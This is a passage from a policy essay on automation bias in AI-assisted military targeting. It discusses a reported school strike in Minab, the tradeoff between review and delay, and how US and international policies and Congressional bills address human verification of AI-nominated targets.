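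Critics often cite the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Lawfare attributes to the United States and says killed more than 150 people, including 120 children. US forces were using AI heavily in targeting at the time, but no public finding attributes the strike to an AI error. In the most recent reporting that Just Security cites, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. Claims that software nominated the school, or that haste led people to approve it, remain allegations. If the reporting is right, someone had good grounds to reject the target, and the failure was that commanders bypassed the warnings.

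### The cost of delay

Military officials can fairly reply that delay also kills people. A real launcher may fire again while an analyst waits for a second image, and the people its rockets endanger have as strong a claim to protection as those near a misidentified target. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. William Bender, a retired Air Force general who favours congressional oversight, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine against controls that constrain AI unnecessarily and lead to missed opportunities.

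The argument about delay is strong for launchers but weaker for buildings, because most buildings will still be there the next day. A commander could require a second review for fixed sites and allow faster decisions on targets that are about to move or fire. Some cases would be hard, such as a warehouse that an enemy is emptying. But the argument doesn't apply to practice on known failures or to a feedback session at the start of a shift, because neither adds time to the decision itself.

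### What policies require

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is the document that addresses automation bias most directly. It is a non-binding American initiative that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote it as saying that states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

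The phrase about approval plausibly covers the reviewer, whereas "relevant personnel" does not clearly do so. But a lecture defining automation bias would satisfy the text as easily as a session with planted errors. The training clauses in Directive 3000.09 and JSP 936 have the same weakness. A provisional May 2025 text from UN talks on autonomous weapons goes a little further. It calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias, and detecting it would require a trial with planted errors.

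Congress has several more specific proposals before it:

- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for additional human review. This is a second review, though it would miss errors that the detector makes with high confidence.
- Senator Adam Schiff's would require testers to assess how people and machines interact, and to test systems in settings with a realistic civilian presence.
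- Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton's would have the Pentagon study when AI improves or degrades the performance of the people who use it.
- A House bill from July, which Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes, would for five years make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI.

The House bill comes closest to what the experiments support, because it requires evidence the detector did not produce. Much would depend on what counts as another source, since an analyst who looks again at the same image is not AI but adds no new evidence. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills describes what training should contain or how it should deal with automation bias.

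The Pentagon's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (Instruction 3000.17, 2023) also sets policy on preventing and investigating harm to civilians. It followed a 2022 action plan that called for guidance on cognitive biases in targeting, to make misidentified targets less likely. The plan's main example was confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. In practice, this is close to automation bias. An analyst who accepts a machine's label of "rocket launcher" and then searches the image for tubes shows both. But guidance written for confirmation bias does not necessarily cover a machine's advice. Neither the plan's objective nor the instruction's stated purpose sets a number of errors that reviewers must catch.

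The instruction appears to remain in force on paper, since a Department of War (2026) memo of 9 June 2026 still lists it among its references. The programme behind it has fared much worse. In a May evaluation of how well the department had carried out the 2022 plan, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officials had in effect been shutting down parts of the plan, although Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposed changes, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported.

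Cutting the civilian-protection programme deprives reviewers of feedback, among other things, because assessments of civilian harm are one of the few ways to learn that an approved target was wrong. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported in August that the backlash might lead the department to restore part of the programme.
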